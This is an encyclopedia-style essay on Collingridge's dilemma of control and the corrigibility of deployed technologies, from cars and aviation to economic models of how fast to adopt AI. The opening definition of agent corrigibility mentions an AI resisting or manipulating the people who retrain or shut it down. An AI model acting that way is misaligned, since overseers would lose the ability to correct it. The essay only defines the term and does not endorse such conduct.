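# Corrigibility of technologies after deployment, and how it compares with corrigibility in AI systems

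## The dilemma of control

Corrigibility is the ease with which people can correct a mistake. The word has two technical uses. Technological corrigibility is how quickly and cheaply a society can discover that adopting a technology was a mistake and then correct it. The British scholar David Collingridge introduced this use in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Agent corrigibility, which AI researchers introduced in 2015, is the disposition of an AI agent (a program that acts on its own in pursuit of a task) to accept correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it.

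Collingridge came to corrigibility through a problem he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

Collingridge's example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people could easily have changed the design or use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have forecast the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on a non-renewable fuel or the effects on social life. By 1980 the harms were plain, but a great deal had grown up around the car. *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from Australia's learned academies (ACOLA), lists roads, car parks and repair facilities, along with rural living and sedentary habits. Changing the car now meant changing many of these as well, a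 condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

### The argument, premise by premise

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so as to avoid them. His complaint was that one or both are usually missing. He called this a dilemma without ever setting it out as one, so Croy did it for him, twice. The first version turns on the age of the technology:

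1. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
2. At the early stage, control is not possible.
3. At the late stage, control is not feasible.
4. So control is either not possible or not feasible.

The second version describes the two options open to someone trying to control a technology. She can try to predict its consequences early, but she fails because such predictions are unreliable. Or she can wait and react to the consequences as they unfold, but by then the technology has become rigid and she fails again. Collingridge called these two branches the "prediction horn" and the "control horn".

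Collingridge thought that most people who tried to escape the dilemma were trying to predict a technology's effects better, often with Bayesian decision theory, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of a choice and picks the option with the best expected result. He considered this hopeless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people can discover their errors but can never prove a decision right in advance. He also thought that early in the life of a technology nobody can even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He therefore advised addressing the problem of control instead, by choosing corrigible technologies, meaning ones that people can still correct later.

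Both of Croy's versions of the dilemma are logically valid, so anyone who believes that societies sometimes control their technologies has to reject at least one of three premises: that people know too little about a technology early on, that the technology is too hard to change later, and that there is no stage in between.

### How well the premises hold

The motor car is awkward evidence for early ignorance. *Early Implementation in America* (Flink, 2010) reports that by 1903 the belief that the car would soon replace the horse was already commonplace. In Britain, a Royal Commission on Motor Cars reported in July 1906, two years before Collingridge's date. Its proposals included a limit of twelve miles an hour in towns and villages, a clearer duty to stop after an accident, and a special penalty for anyone drunk in charge of a car (The Spectator, 1906). *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars* (Progress,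 1906) added that the commissioners wanted to make troublesome smoke and excessive noise an offence and to spend motor taxes on stronger roads. Three weeks before the report, an MP had asked the responsible minister about the danger to health and damage to property from motor dust, and the minister replied that he had received complaints and passed them to the Commission (Hansard, 1906).

So people knew about the accidents, noise, fumes, dust and road damage when the Commission counted only 88,600 cars, but they did not know about the rest of Croy's list. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on which risks societies have managed well and badly, gives a reason for the difference. He writes that new technologies can do harm in familiar ways. Even disruptive innovations involve the same chemical elements as older technologies, and many of their risks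 come from flows of material or energy, such as exhaust gases and wastes, that scientists can measure and already understand.

Ignorance of a harm is real when scientists do not yet know how the harm occurs. A commissioner in 1906 could see and smell exhaust smoke, but the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not discover until the 1950s that car emissions were producing the photochemical smog over Los Angeles. Parson counts such late discoveries among the hardest cases, because the product is already in wide use, the science is at first open to honest doubt, and the product's makers have a strong incentive to prolong that doubt.

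People can also know about a harm without knowing how large it will become. The number of cars had risen from 51,000 in sixteen months, and the commissioners had all the evidence about dust and danger, but they still recommended abolishing the general speed limit of twenty miles an hour. They may have been right to, since they kept the offence of dangerous driving and proposed lower limits where people lived. But they could not tell from this evidence what tens of millions of cars would do to a city.

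Early change was also less easy than the story implies. *Progress* reported that police in 46 of 88 counties made no use of the speed limit and relied instead on the law against reckless driving. Heavy vehicles already faced a limit of five miles an hour on certain roads. According to Cunnane in *Royal conclusions*, a trade-press history of transport law, that limit was tolerable only because the authorities rarely enforced it. A young technology has few industries and little infrastructure built around it, so it is easy to change if the authorities can agree on a rule and apply it, but in 1906 they had trouble with both.

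The premise that technologies are hard to control once established is weaker than the one about not knowing their effects early on. Croy writes that late control is "not feasible", but Collingridge wrote only that it "has become costly and slow", which means it is still possible. Parson points out that regulators did clean up cars, although they started only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the roads. He regards the dilemma in its extreme form as "clearly refuted by historical experience".

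Parson's explanation partly contradicts Collingridge's. As a technology grows, it does create interests that defend it, but its harm also becomes harder to deny. Meanwhile, engineers demonstrate better and cheaper remedies, which weakens the claim that nothing can be done. Advocates of control therefore tend to lose the first one or two disputes and do better later. Parson adds that this holds only if the environment can withstand the delay without a sudden collapse or an irreversible loss.

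Civil aviation is another mature technology that changed a good deal. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) puts a passenger's risk of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 per departure in the United States or Canada in 1959, and at 1 in 29 million in the United States or the European Union in recent years. It credits increasingly strict safety rules. Two figures sixty years apart cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rules rather than from better engines and instruments, but they show that a technology can still change after wide adoption. In Parson's account, knowledge was poor because aviation systems are complex and severe failures are rare, but control was unusually good because aviation had a limited number of competent operators, standard designs, several layers of safeguards, and almost no one in favour of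 laxer safety.

Parson finds the same imbalance, in a more extreme form, in the first experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Experts could not agree whether a catastrophe was possible. But the work took place in laboratories that depended on funders and colleagues, and the researchers could hold a moratorium while they assessed the risk. Nothing terrible followed, though Parson concedes that this may have been luck, given how little they knew.

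Cars became cleaner and aeroplanes safer, but both stayed in use. These cases are evidence that societies can improve an entrenched technology, but they provide little evidence about whether societies can get rid of one.

Croy rejects the remaining assumption, that a technology is either too young to understand or too old to change. He argues that knowledge comes by degrees, and that people can escape the dilemma by "slipping between the horns", which means acting in the period when they can already make some reliable predictions. He compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, which was also a new product but had consequences that people could forecast far better. Collingridge offers no test for when a technology counts as new, and Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, likewise object that he is vague about what "early" and "late" mean.

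Whether there is a usable middle period depends on the case, and Croy calls it an empirical matter. There was one for dust and noise, but hardly any for smog, because the discovery came after mass adoption. The dilemma is therefore most severe for harms whose mechanism nobody has yet identified, and nobody can plan specifically for those harms.

Liebert and Schmidt also find an assumption about power in the dilemma, alongside those about time and knowledge. It assumes that a controller, typically a politician, steers the technology from outside, but engineers, researchers and users continually shape it from inside. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports similar complaints that Collingridge separated technology from society, and his reply that the story of a technology obviously includes its institutions. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, but if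 insiders can correct a technology while building it, there are more chances to act than a choice between early and late regulation suggests.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Parson expects the difficult cases to become more common. Some will involve new mechanisms of harm. Others will involve technologies whose risks depend mainly on how people choose to use them, such as smartphones used by drivers. Still others will come from loosely defined fields, such as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, which include many activities with different risks. He proposes two changes.

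The first is to allow disciplined speculation in official risk assessment. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability and try to set bounds on what could happen, without waiting for the standard of proof that a scientific journal would demand. The second is to impose controls earlier, on weaker evidence, and to design them so that the authorities can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn more. Parson gives the example of gene-editing kits, which sold for about $200 at the time. Once thousands of hobbyists own one, regulators can do little, so they must either intervene earlier or hope for the best. Parson acknowledges that this approach would shift power from elected bodies to technical agencies, and that the firms they regulate would have reason to ask how they could appeal.

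Adam Thierer distrusts early intervention. In a 2018 post on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he argued that the dilemma carries "an implicit solution", which is to control technologies preemptively while they are young. He ties this solution to the Precautionary Principle, under which developers must show that an innovation is harmless before they may proceed. He objects that regulators would be acting against hypothetical harms, and that scholars who call for early intervention rarely explain exactly what regulators should do.

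Some people do use the dilemma as he describes. Eguiluz and colleagues invoke it to defend the European Union's AI Act. But they also name mechanisms, such as regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that the authorities can suspend if serious risks appear. They answer the charge that the harms are hypothetical with actual cases, including a faked audio recording of a candidate that spread during Slovakia's 2023 election.

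Thierer's reading of Collingridge is doubtful. The difficulty of predicting a new technology's harms counts against early prohibition as much as for it, because an authority that cannot foresee the harm does not know what to prohibit. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. There he recommends keeping several options open, moving in small steps, continuing to look for errors, and being wary of very large installations with long lead times, but not banning untested technologies. Still, Liebert and Schmidt remark that anyone who applied his criteria strictly might end up developing no new technologies, so correcting the misreading does not remove Thierer's worry.

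### Terms for AI, and three kinds of correction

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is the automatic process that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does better on examples or tasks that its developer has chosen. Retraining adjusts them again later to change what the model does. Deployment is the step from development into actual use.

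A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud company's computers. Users access it over a network and never receive the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, copy and alter them. An agent is a system that, when given a task, can run software, send messages or make purchases with little supervision.

People can correct a technology already in use by modifying, constraining or withdrawing it. Modifying it means changing how it works, as when a carmaker replaces a faulty brake part in cars it has already sold. Constraining it means limiting who may use it or for what, as when a speed limit restricts drivers without changing their cars. Withdrawing it means ending its use, as when a manufacturer recalls a dangerous kettle and refunds buyers instead of replacing it.

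One measure can depend on another. The Royal Commission's proposed speed limit of five miles an hour for heavy cars would have applied only to those with "non-resilient" tyres, so an owner could have avoided it by fitting resilient ones. A ban on new sales leaves everything already sold in use, so it does not by itself withdraw a technology.

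## What makes a decision about technology corrigible

Collingridge defined a decision as corrigible if a mistake in it can be discovered and corrected quickly and cheaply, and does only small damage (Croy quotes the definition in full). Corrigibility in this sense does not depend on how likely the decision is to be mistaken, so a careful decision can be much harder to correct than a reckless one.

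### What a mistake costs

The cost of a mistake has several parts. Monitoring for faults costs money. The decision causes losses until someone finds the fault, and then throughout the response time, which is the time from discovery until the remedy takes effect. These losses make up the error cost. Collingridge called the cost of applying the remedy the control cost.

He did not use "control cost" consistently. In a passage that Croy quotes, he wrote that people usually pay for corrigibility with "high control costs". Here he presumably meant the cost of staying able to correct a decision, such as the cost of spare capacity or regular inspections. He can't have meant the cost of the remedy, because an expensive remedy makes a decision hard to correct. Unlike the cost of a remedy, the cost of staying able to correct a decision is paid in advance, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

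In an example with invented figures, a town can heat its homes from one central plant or from many small units. Either choice, if mistaken, wastes £20 million a year until the town replaces the system. The control cost here is the value of the equipment the town has to write off.

| | Central plant | Small units |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the fault shows | 5 | 2 |
| Years to replace the system | 10 | 1 |
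| Error cost at £20 million a year | £300 million | £60 million |
| Control cost | £400 million | £40 million |
| Total cost of a mistake | £700 million | £100 million |

The small units are far more corrigible, but suppose they also cost £300 million more over their life, whether or not the town has made a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is *p* for both systems, the town's expected loss is £700*p* million with the central plant and £(300 + 100*p*) million with the small units. These are equal when *p* is one half, so the small units are the better choice only if the town is more likely than not to be making a mistake. A town with reasonable confidence in its engineers should build the central plant.

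The threshold depends on the size of the loss. If a faulty system wasted £60 million a year instead of £20 million, a mistake would cost £1,300 million with the central plant and £220 million with the small units, and the small units would make financial sense once the chance of a mistake exceeded about 28 per cent. Croy objects that nobody can supply such figures early in a technology's life.

The example still helps explain why Collingridge cared more about control than prediction. Suppose inspectors found the fault in the central plant on the day it opened. The town would still lose £200 million during the ten years it took to replace the plant and write off £400 million, so perfect monitoring would save only £100 million of the £700 million. To save the rest, the town would have to discover the mistake before building the plant, and Collingridge did not think people could count on doing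 so.

### Choosing without a forecast

Collingridge advised people who have to decide without a forecast to make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep their future options open. He regarded these as three ways of giving the same advice.

His argument for this, as Croy quotes it, begins with a controller who steers a system through an environment. She receives signals about how the system is behaving and can adjust some of its settings, but each adjustment takes time to work. She cannot predict how well the system will do, because that depends on an environment she does not understand. So if she has to choose between two systems, she can compare only the systems themselves, by how quickly each one responds to an adjustment and how much performance it loses in the meantime. Our town does not know what fuel will cost in twenty years, but it can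 find out how long a boiler takes to replace. If the system responds quickly and with little loss of performance, decisions about it are easy to correct, and the town can still choose the alternatives it did not choose at first.

The advice about options is the weakest of the three. Croy replies that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number of options is always practically infinite, so it makes no sense to maximise it. He adds that people need more *desirable* options, which they cannot identify without some ability to predict. He is right that nobody can count options in general, but the rule is still useful if it covers only different ways of doing the same job. This is roughly how Genus and Stirling interpret it when they say that a society with a range of technical options does not have to rely on any one of them.

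The rules are based on the idea, taken from Popper, that nobody can prove a decision right in advance. Collingridge contrasted this fallibilism with what he called justificationism, the view that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling add that justificationism pressures decision-makers to suppress doubts and hide gaps in their knowledge. Popper held that science advances by refuting conjectures, and Collingridge similarly held that a decision about technology is reasonable if people keep looking for its flaws and can act on what they find. He therefore wanted monitoring to continue for as long as debate was possible, and to include technologies that were already entrenched.

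The analogy with science is imperfect because a town that abandons a heating plant that proves to be a mistake loses £400 million, far more than the work a scientist loses by giving up a refuted theory. Collingridge's answer was to keep each step small. He took this from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured modest changes to existing arrangements, with the groups likely to be affected adjusting to one another along the way. Collingridge even said that we ought to avoid decisions we cannot take incrementally. Genus and Stirling point out that this advice is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand large and urgent changes. They suggest that small steps can sometimes add up to a transformation, but concede that the tension remains.

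### How to recognise an inflexible technology

Collingridge identified four signs of inflexibility that a controller can look for without a forecast: a long lead time, large units, high capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied them to system-built high-rise buildings, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

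Each sign makes a mistake worse in some way. A plant that takes ten years to build provides no operating experience until it is finished, and its replacement may take as long again. A town that depends on one large unit for heating cannot test a change on just a tenth of its supply. High capital intensity means that most of the money is spent before the first home gets any heat, which is why Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knew how much a remedy would cost. Specialised infrastructure, such as a network of hot-water pipes, may be worthless once the plant has closed. Large systems often produce more cheaply as long as they work, so people who choose small ones usually give up some of those savings.

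In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) draws on Collingridge's later work to add social causes of inflexibility. Decision-making may be centralised, one organisation may employ most of the experts, and the people involved may share a strong sense of technical mission. Together, these conditions can produce a powerful coalition against change.

Collingridge used the motor car as an example of a technology that had become hard to change, yet it looks quite flexible by three of the four signs. A car is a small unit, it is quick to build, and its owner can sell it quickly. Only its dependence on roads and filling stations suggests inflexibility. Bergen notes that repeated adoption can make a technology inflexible even if it has no strong tendency to become so. The four signs are therefore better at identifying projects that are hard to correct from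 the start than products that become hard to correct as millions of people buy them.

### Forecasts that come true

A mistake can also stay hidden because people adapt to it. Collingridge found a case of this in energy planning and called it the "hedging circle". Planners are afraid of running short, so they make generous assumptions about how fast the economy and energy demand will grow. They then build to match, using the few kinds of large power station they already have. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so the forecast appears to have been correct and the planners do the same again.

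The circle depends on planners counting only one kind of error. If they worry about falling short of forecast demand but ignore the cost of building too much, another large plant will look safer than decentralised supply or energy efficiency. Suppose our town builds a plant with room for growth and sells the spare heat cheaply. Households see no reason to insulate their lofts, and within a few years they are using all the heat the plant can produce. An official who compares the forecast with actual demand will find no mistake. To find one, she would need another case for comparison, such as a neighbouring town that spent the money on insulation. This is another reason to keep several technologies in use, since people can then judge each one against the others.

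When consumption does not rise to meet supply, the extra capacity stands idle and the mistake is easy to see.

### Neighbouring ideas

Genus and Stirling find a distinction in Collingridge's work between corrigibility and controllability, although he treated easy correction and easy control as equivalent. On their reading, corrigibility includes how easily people can correct a specific error, while controllability concerns how effectively, cheaply and promptly society at large can influence the direction in which a technology develops. For example, a gas company may correct individual errors easily, repairing every leak within a day, while residents have no control over whether their town keeps using gas.

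Reversibility is more demanding. Bergen proposes that a technology is reversible only if people can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its undesirable material, institutional or symbolic outcomes. He describes Collingridge's flexibility as "less severe" than this and similar to what he calls partial reversal, in which people undo some elements of a technology but leave most of it in place. For example, the regulators who cleaned up car exhausts corrected a problem with cars without reversing their adoption.

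Stopping a technology may also leave its effects behind, as radioactive waste remains after a country closes its reactors. Collingridge's definition covers this too, because irreversible damage is an error cost that nobody can end. But his definition also depends on the speed and expense of correction, which Bergen's two conditions do not mention. A country that needed forty years and a fortune to remove a technology might eventually satisfy both conditions, even though the original decision was not easy to correct.

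The idea of responsiveness comes from responsible innovation, a movement in research policy that asks scientists, funders and firms to anticipate the social effects of their work while they are still doing it, consult widely, reflect on their purposes and motives, and respond to what they learn. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of Horizon 2020, its research funding programme. In a 2013 paper that Genus and Stirling quote, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten describe responsiveness as the capacity to change shape or direction as circumstances and public values change. This is broader than corrigibility, which is about correcting mistakes. People may also want to change a technology that works as intended, because they no longer want what it was designed to do.

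Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover, when something goes wrong. In a list of conditions for responsible experiments with technology, which Bergen reproduces, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates resilience from avoiding lock-in, being able and willing to stop, and reversing harm. Van de Poel is right to separate them, because resilience can help or hinder correction. A hospital that can fall back on paper records can switch off a faulty computer system and keep working. But if a backup takes over unnoticed every time the main system fails, it may be years before anyone realizes that the main system was a mistake.

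### Who does the correcting

Collingridge's definition does not specify who has to discover the mistake or who suffers from it in the meantime, and these may be different people. If a landlord installs heaters that are cheap to buy and expensive to run, his tenants will easily discover the mistake within one winter, but he may never find out or care. The tenants' discovery does them no good unless they can make him act.

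This is roughly why Genus and Stirling want to add accountability to responsible innovation. They complain that its advocates deal mainly with researchers, funders, policymakers and firms, and pay less attention to citizens and campaign groups. Public consultations are often marginal, while other people make the important commitments elsewhere. They also warn that discussion may focus on how to introduce a technology that powerful organisations already favour, with hardly anyone asking whether to choose a different one.

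Collingridge was suspicious of the scientific experts who usually look for mistakes. He thought they tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. He also gave institutional reasons why expert bias goes undiscovered. One side of a dispute may have much more money for research than the other, a few experts may dominate a field, and official secrecy may protect important facts from criticism. But he saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, and wanted institutions that expected them to disagree.

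He also wanted different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling welcome this, but note that he never explained how to identify the affected groups in advance or ensure that weaker ones had any influence. Vetoes can also block corrections. A veto can stop a town from building a bad plant, but once the plant exists, its operator can veto closing it. If every group must agree to a correction, the response time may become very long.

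Genus and Stirling propose holding decision-makers to account for the qualities of a technology now, instead of waiting to see what harm it does. These qualities are inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. On this view, residents could criticise a council for choosing a plant that takes ten years to replace, even if the plant has not yet gone wrong. This fits Collingridge's claim that people can judge flexibility without a forecast. But the paper is a critical review of ideas and does not test the effects of wider participation, which might lead people to find mistakes sooner without leading them to correct those mistakes faster.

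*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews 72 sources on how countries and institutions try to keep control over the AI systems they use. Tran proposes the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to connect a well-supported challenge to a decision that changes practice. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to someone with the authority to respond, a reasoned answer that others can review, and the practical power to carry it out. An advisory panel does not meet this standard if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. An institution may keep a system after a challenge and still meet the standard, as long as it documents its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision.

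Tran's other term, "retained option value", means the practical scope for changing course after an institution has committed its resources. A hospital might modify a system, move to another supplier, return to a simpler process, or end one application while continuing to treat patients. Whether an alternative is feasible depends on the decision, the standard of service people will accept, the resources available and the time allowed. This partly answers Croy's complaint about counting options, because people can check whether a particular hospital could change a particular system by next year. They still have to predict something, but they do not need to know what will go wrong.

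Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order staff to suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but nobody has a duty to consider the evidence against the present one. Collingridge would presumably have found both decisions hard to correct, but the hospitals need different remedies. The first should pay for a fallback and practise using it, while the second should give someone the job of answering complaints. The second hospital also shows that the date of discovery can be ambiguous. If a nurse notices a fault in January and the board hears of it in September, measuring the response time from September leaves out eight months of losses.

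Tran regards a tested transfer of data, a funded plan for keeping the service going and staff who still have the necessary skills as better evidence that an institution can change course than a list of rival suppliers or a contractual right to leave. An actual change of supplier does not prove much either, since the institution may only have been reacting to a price rise or a budget cut. To show that correction worked, investigators would have to trace a particular concern to the person who decided on it, and then to what changed as a result. Tran has not done this for any case. He bases his two proposed concepts on existing literature, and he acknowledges that the national indicators he examines largely do not measure correction or feasible exit.

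## What it is worth paying to keep a technology correctable

Croy argues that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much a hospital should spend on a fallback system.

### How much corrigibility to buy

Croy's objection has four steps:

1. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer cannot spend the whole budget on finding and correcting errors.
2. To decide how much to spend, the developer needs some estimate of how likely mistakes are and how much damage they will do.
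3. Collingridge holds that nobody can make such estimates early in a technology's life.
4. So at that stage the developer cannot tell whether any given amount of corrigibility is worth its price.

Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring how cars would affect the air, since nobody had the foresight or the instruments. Croy finds this ironic, because the early stage of a technology is also when Collingridge most wanted people to choose corrigible designs.

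Collingridge would reply that a controller can judge flexibility from the system alone, without a forecast. But people build technologies for benefits that exceed the costs, not for flexibility itself. Some mistakes are certain to happen, but that does not show they will be frequent or serious enough to justify the expense of flexibility. In Croy's view, a developer also can't determine whether the expense is justified by counting options.

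Croy adds that a pressing goal can make it reasonable to accept less flexibility. His examples are the race to the moon, the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first in a market. The last example is the weakest, because only the firm is in a hurry, but its mistakes may harm other people.

He also denies that ignorance supports Collingridge's advice. People who knew nothing about the alternatives would have no reason to prefer the corrigible one, and might as well choose at random or divide their money equally. People who know a little should develop a varied set of alternatives. As their forecasts improve, variety matters less, and reliable knowledge of a danger can justify paying for corrigibility outright. He therefore proposes the weaker rule that some corrigible options should always be under development.

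Croy applies the rule to educational software. Some programs make teaching decisions themselves, while others give a teacher information and let her decide. He considers the second kind easier to correct, because a teacher can adapt to an unusual pupil, but he wants developers to pursue both equally vigorously.

The repaired rule requires less foresight than Collingridge's and gives people an alternative to switch to, but it doesn't make switching cheap. If every school adopts the automated tutor, the advisory program helps only if schools can still afford to switch. The rule also leaves open how much to spend on alternatives, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

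### The price of a way out

Economists who study irreversible decisions, including Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), Claude Henry (1974), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treat the ability to reverse a decision as an option with a price. A small example shows how to calculate that price.

Suppose a technology would be used for two periods. With probability 0.8 it is harmless and yields 10 in each period, and with probability 0.2 it is harmful and loses 50 in each. One period of use reveals which is true. If it is harmful, society may be able to withdraw it after the first period at a cost of *k*. Future gains and losses count the same as present ones.

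| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt with no way back | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Adopt, and withdraw if harmful | −2 | 8 − 0.2*k* | 6 − 0.2*k* |
| Wait, and learn without adopting | 0 | 8 | 8 |

One period's use has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, so permanent adoption is worth −4. If society can withdraw the technology, the second period yields 10 with probability 0.8 and costs *k* with probability 0.2. Adoption then beats doing nothing as long as *k* is below 30. If *k* is between 30 and 50, society should not adopt the technology. But if it has already done so and discovers the harm, it should still withdraw it, because another period of use would lose 50.

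Free withdrawal turns a technology that nobody should adopt into one worth 6, so society should pay up to 6 in advance for it. The value of free withdrawal depends on the chance of harm, as Croy says it must. When that chance is 1 per cent, permanent adoption is already worth 18.8, and free withdrawal adds only 0.5. Free withdrawal is worth most, about 8.3, when the chance of harm is one in six and permanent adoption breaks even. It is worth nothing when the chance is above two in seven, because the expected loss in the first period is then too large to justify adopting the technology.

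The example also gives Collingridge's argument some support. An analyst who evaluated only permanent adoption would reject the technology, even though it is a good bet if it can be withdrawn cheaply. If two systems do the same work at the same price, society can choose the one with the lower *k* without estimating any probability.

When the more corrigible system costs more, a rough estimate of the chance of harm may still be enough to decide whether it is worth the extra cost. Suppose the harm would be about 50, and society can pay 1 in advance for the ability to withdraw the technology at a cost of 10. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of harm is between 2.5 and about 24 per cent. But this range depends on knowing the size of the harm, and Croy doubts that anyone has that kind of figure early on.

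The example makes withdrawal look better than it is in two ways. It treats *k* as fixed, although withdrawal usually becomes more expensive as other things adjust to a technology, and it assumes the damage stops when use stops.

Waiting is worth 8, more than either kind of adoption, because society avoids the expected loss of 2 in the first period and never has to pay *k*. But this holds only if people can discover the harm while nobody is using the technology. Otherwise, they learn nothing by waiting. Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree about this assumption.

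### How fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for adopting such technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If one occurs, the sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, and they learn this at the same rate however few sectors have switched.

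A sector should switch when

annual gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the annual rate at which the disaster would then arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the present value of what it would lose by being stuck. In their illustration *μ* starts at 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and *η* is one half. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

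On these figures, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for damage grows too, and because its distant benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. This applies only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

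The 60-year result depends heavily on the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, and in the slower case the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent. At those rates, a permanent loss that grows with the technology has a present value of 500 times the first year's loss. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the multiple would be about 83 and the wait would be shorter. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their parameters.

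Private firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate for every sector would slow adoption but could not change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They call this temporary ban a regulatory sandbox, though it is not a supervised trial.

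Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the idea that people learn about a technology's harms equally fast whether or not anyone uses it. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through use. Laboratory tests suit drugs and building materials, but a new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first and change how people behave only after wide deployment.

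Gans's model has two periods, like the example above. Under learning by doing, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Gans asks whether the possibility of learning should make a planner adopt AI faster or slower than she would without it. He calls her optimistic if she would adopt AI based on what she already knows, and pessimistic if she would not.

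| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

In the example, if the chance of harm is 20 per cent and withdrawal is free, adopting everywhere at once is worth 6, while adopting in half the economy is worth only 2. Adopting in less than a quarter loses money, because a trial that small would usually miss the harm.

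If adoption is permanent, a planner who can learn by doing may adopt a technology either less or more widely than one who can't. At a 15 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt it everywhere, but one who could learn by doing would adopt it in about 57 per cent of the economy, to limit exposure she couldn't reverse. At 18 per cent, the first planner would adopt it nowhere, but the second would adopt it in about 46 per cent of the economy, accepting some permanent exposure to find out whether it is harmful.

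Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic planner should slow adoption if she cannot reverse it. They disagree when adoption is reversible or the planner starts out pessimistic. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption might help people learn, but leave the question to future work.

Neither assumption fits every harm. Testers can look for some dangerous capabilities before release, but they can't observe how millions of people will change their habits. Gans probably exaggerates the scale needed for learning. If a product injures one user in a thousand, a trial with 1 per cent of a large population should reveal it. Gans's own opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommended small-scale experiments over a pause, which makes most sense if small trials reveal more than his model allows.

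Gans's results also suggest that corrigibility and urgent goals conflict less than Croy thought. A planner who can withdraw AI cheaply has a reason to adopt it sooner, so spending on reversibility can speed up adoption. Gans also recommends public funding for AI designs that the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant design proves harmful. This is close to the solution Croy proposed.

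*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) uses similar reasoning to compare a single firm's options of running a limited trial, waiting, or deploying fully. A trial makes sense when it builds skills that the firm can still use after the current AI model is obsolete. Waiting is better when a trial would build few such skills and the firm gains a lot by keeping its options open. Outsiders can't judge a firm's timing from its level of adoption alone, because a firm with many pilots may be learning or may be unable to commit.

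### Speed limits and the value of delay

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success.

They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that she revises as evidence arrives. If a firm biased towards growth still chooses to stay below the cap, its caution is also good for society, so the regulator doesn't need to push it to expand. When the number of possible scales is finite, no other policy both achieves this worst-case result and never gives her a reason to abandon it partway through.

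The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself. To do this she needs a probability that the technology is harmful, so Croy's objection applies to the cap too. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

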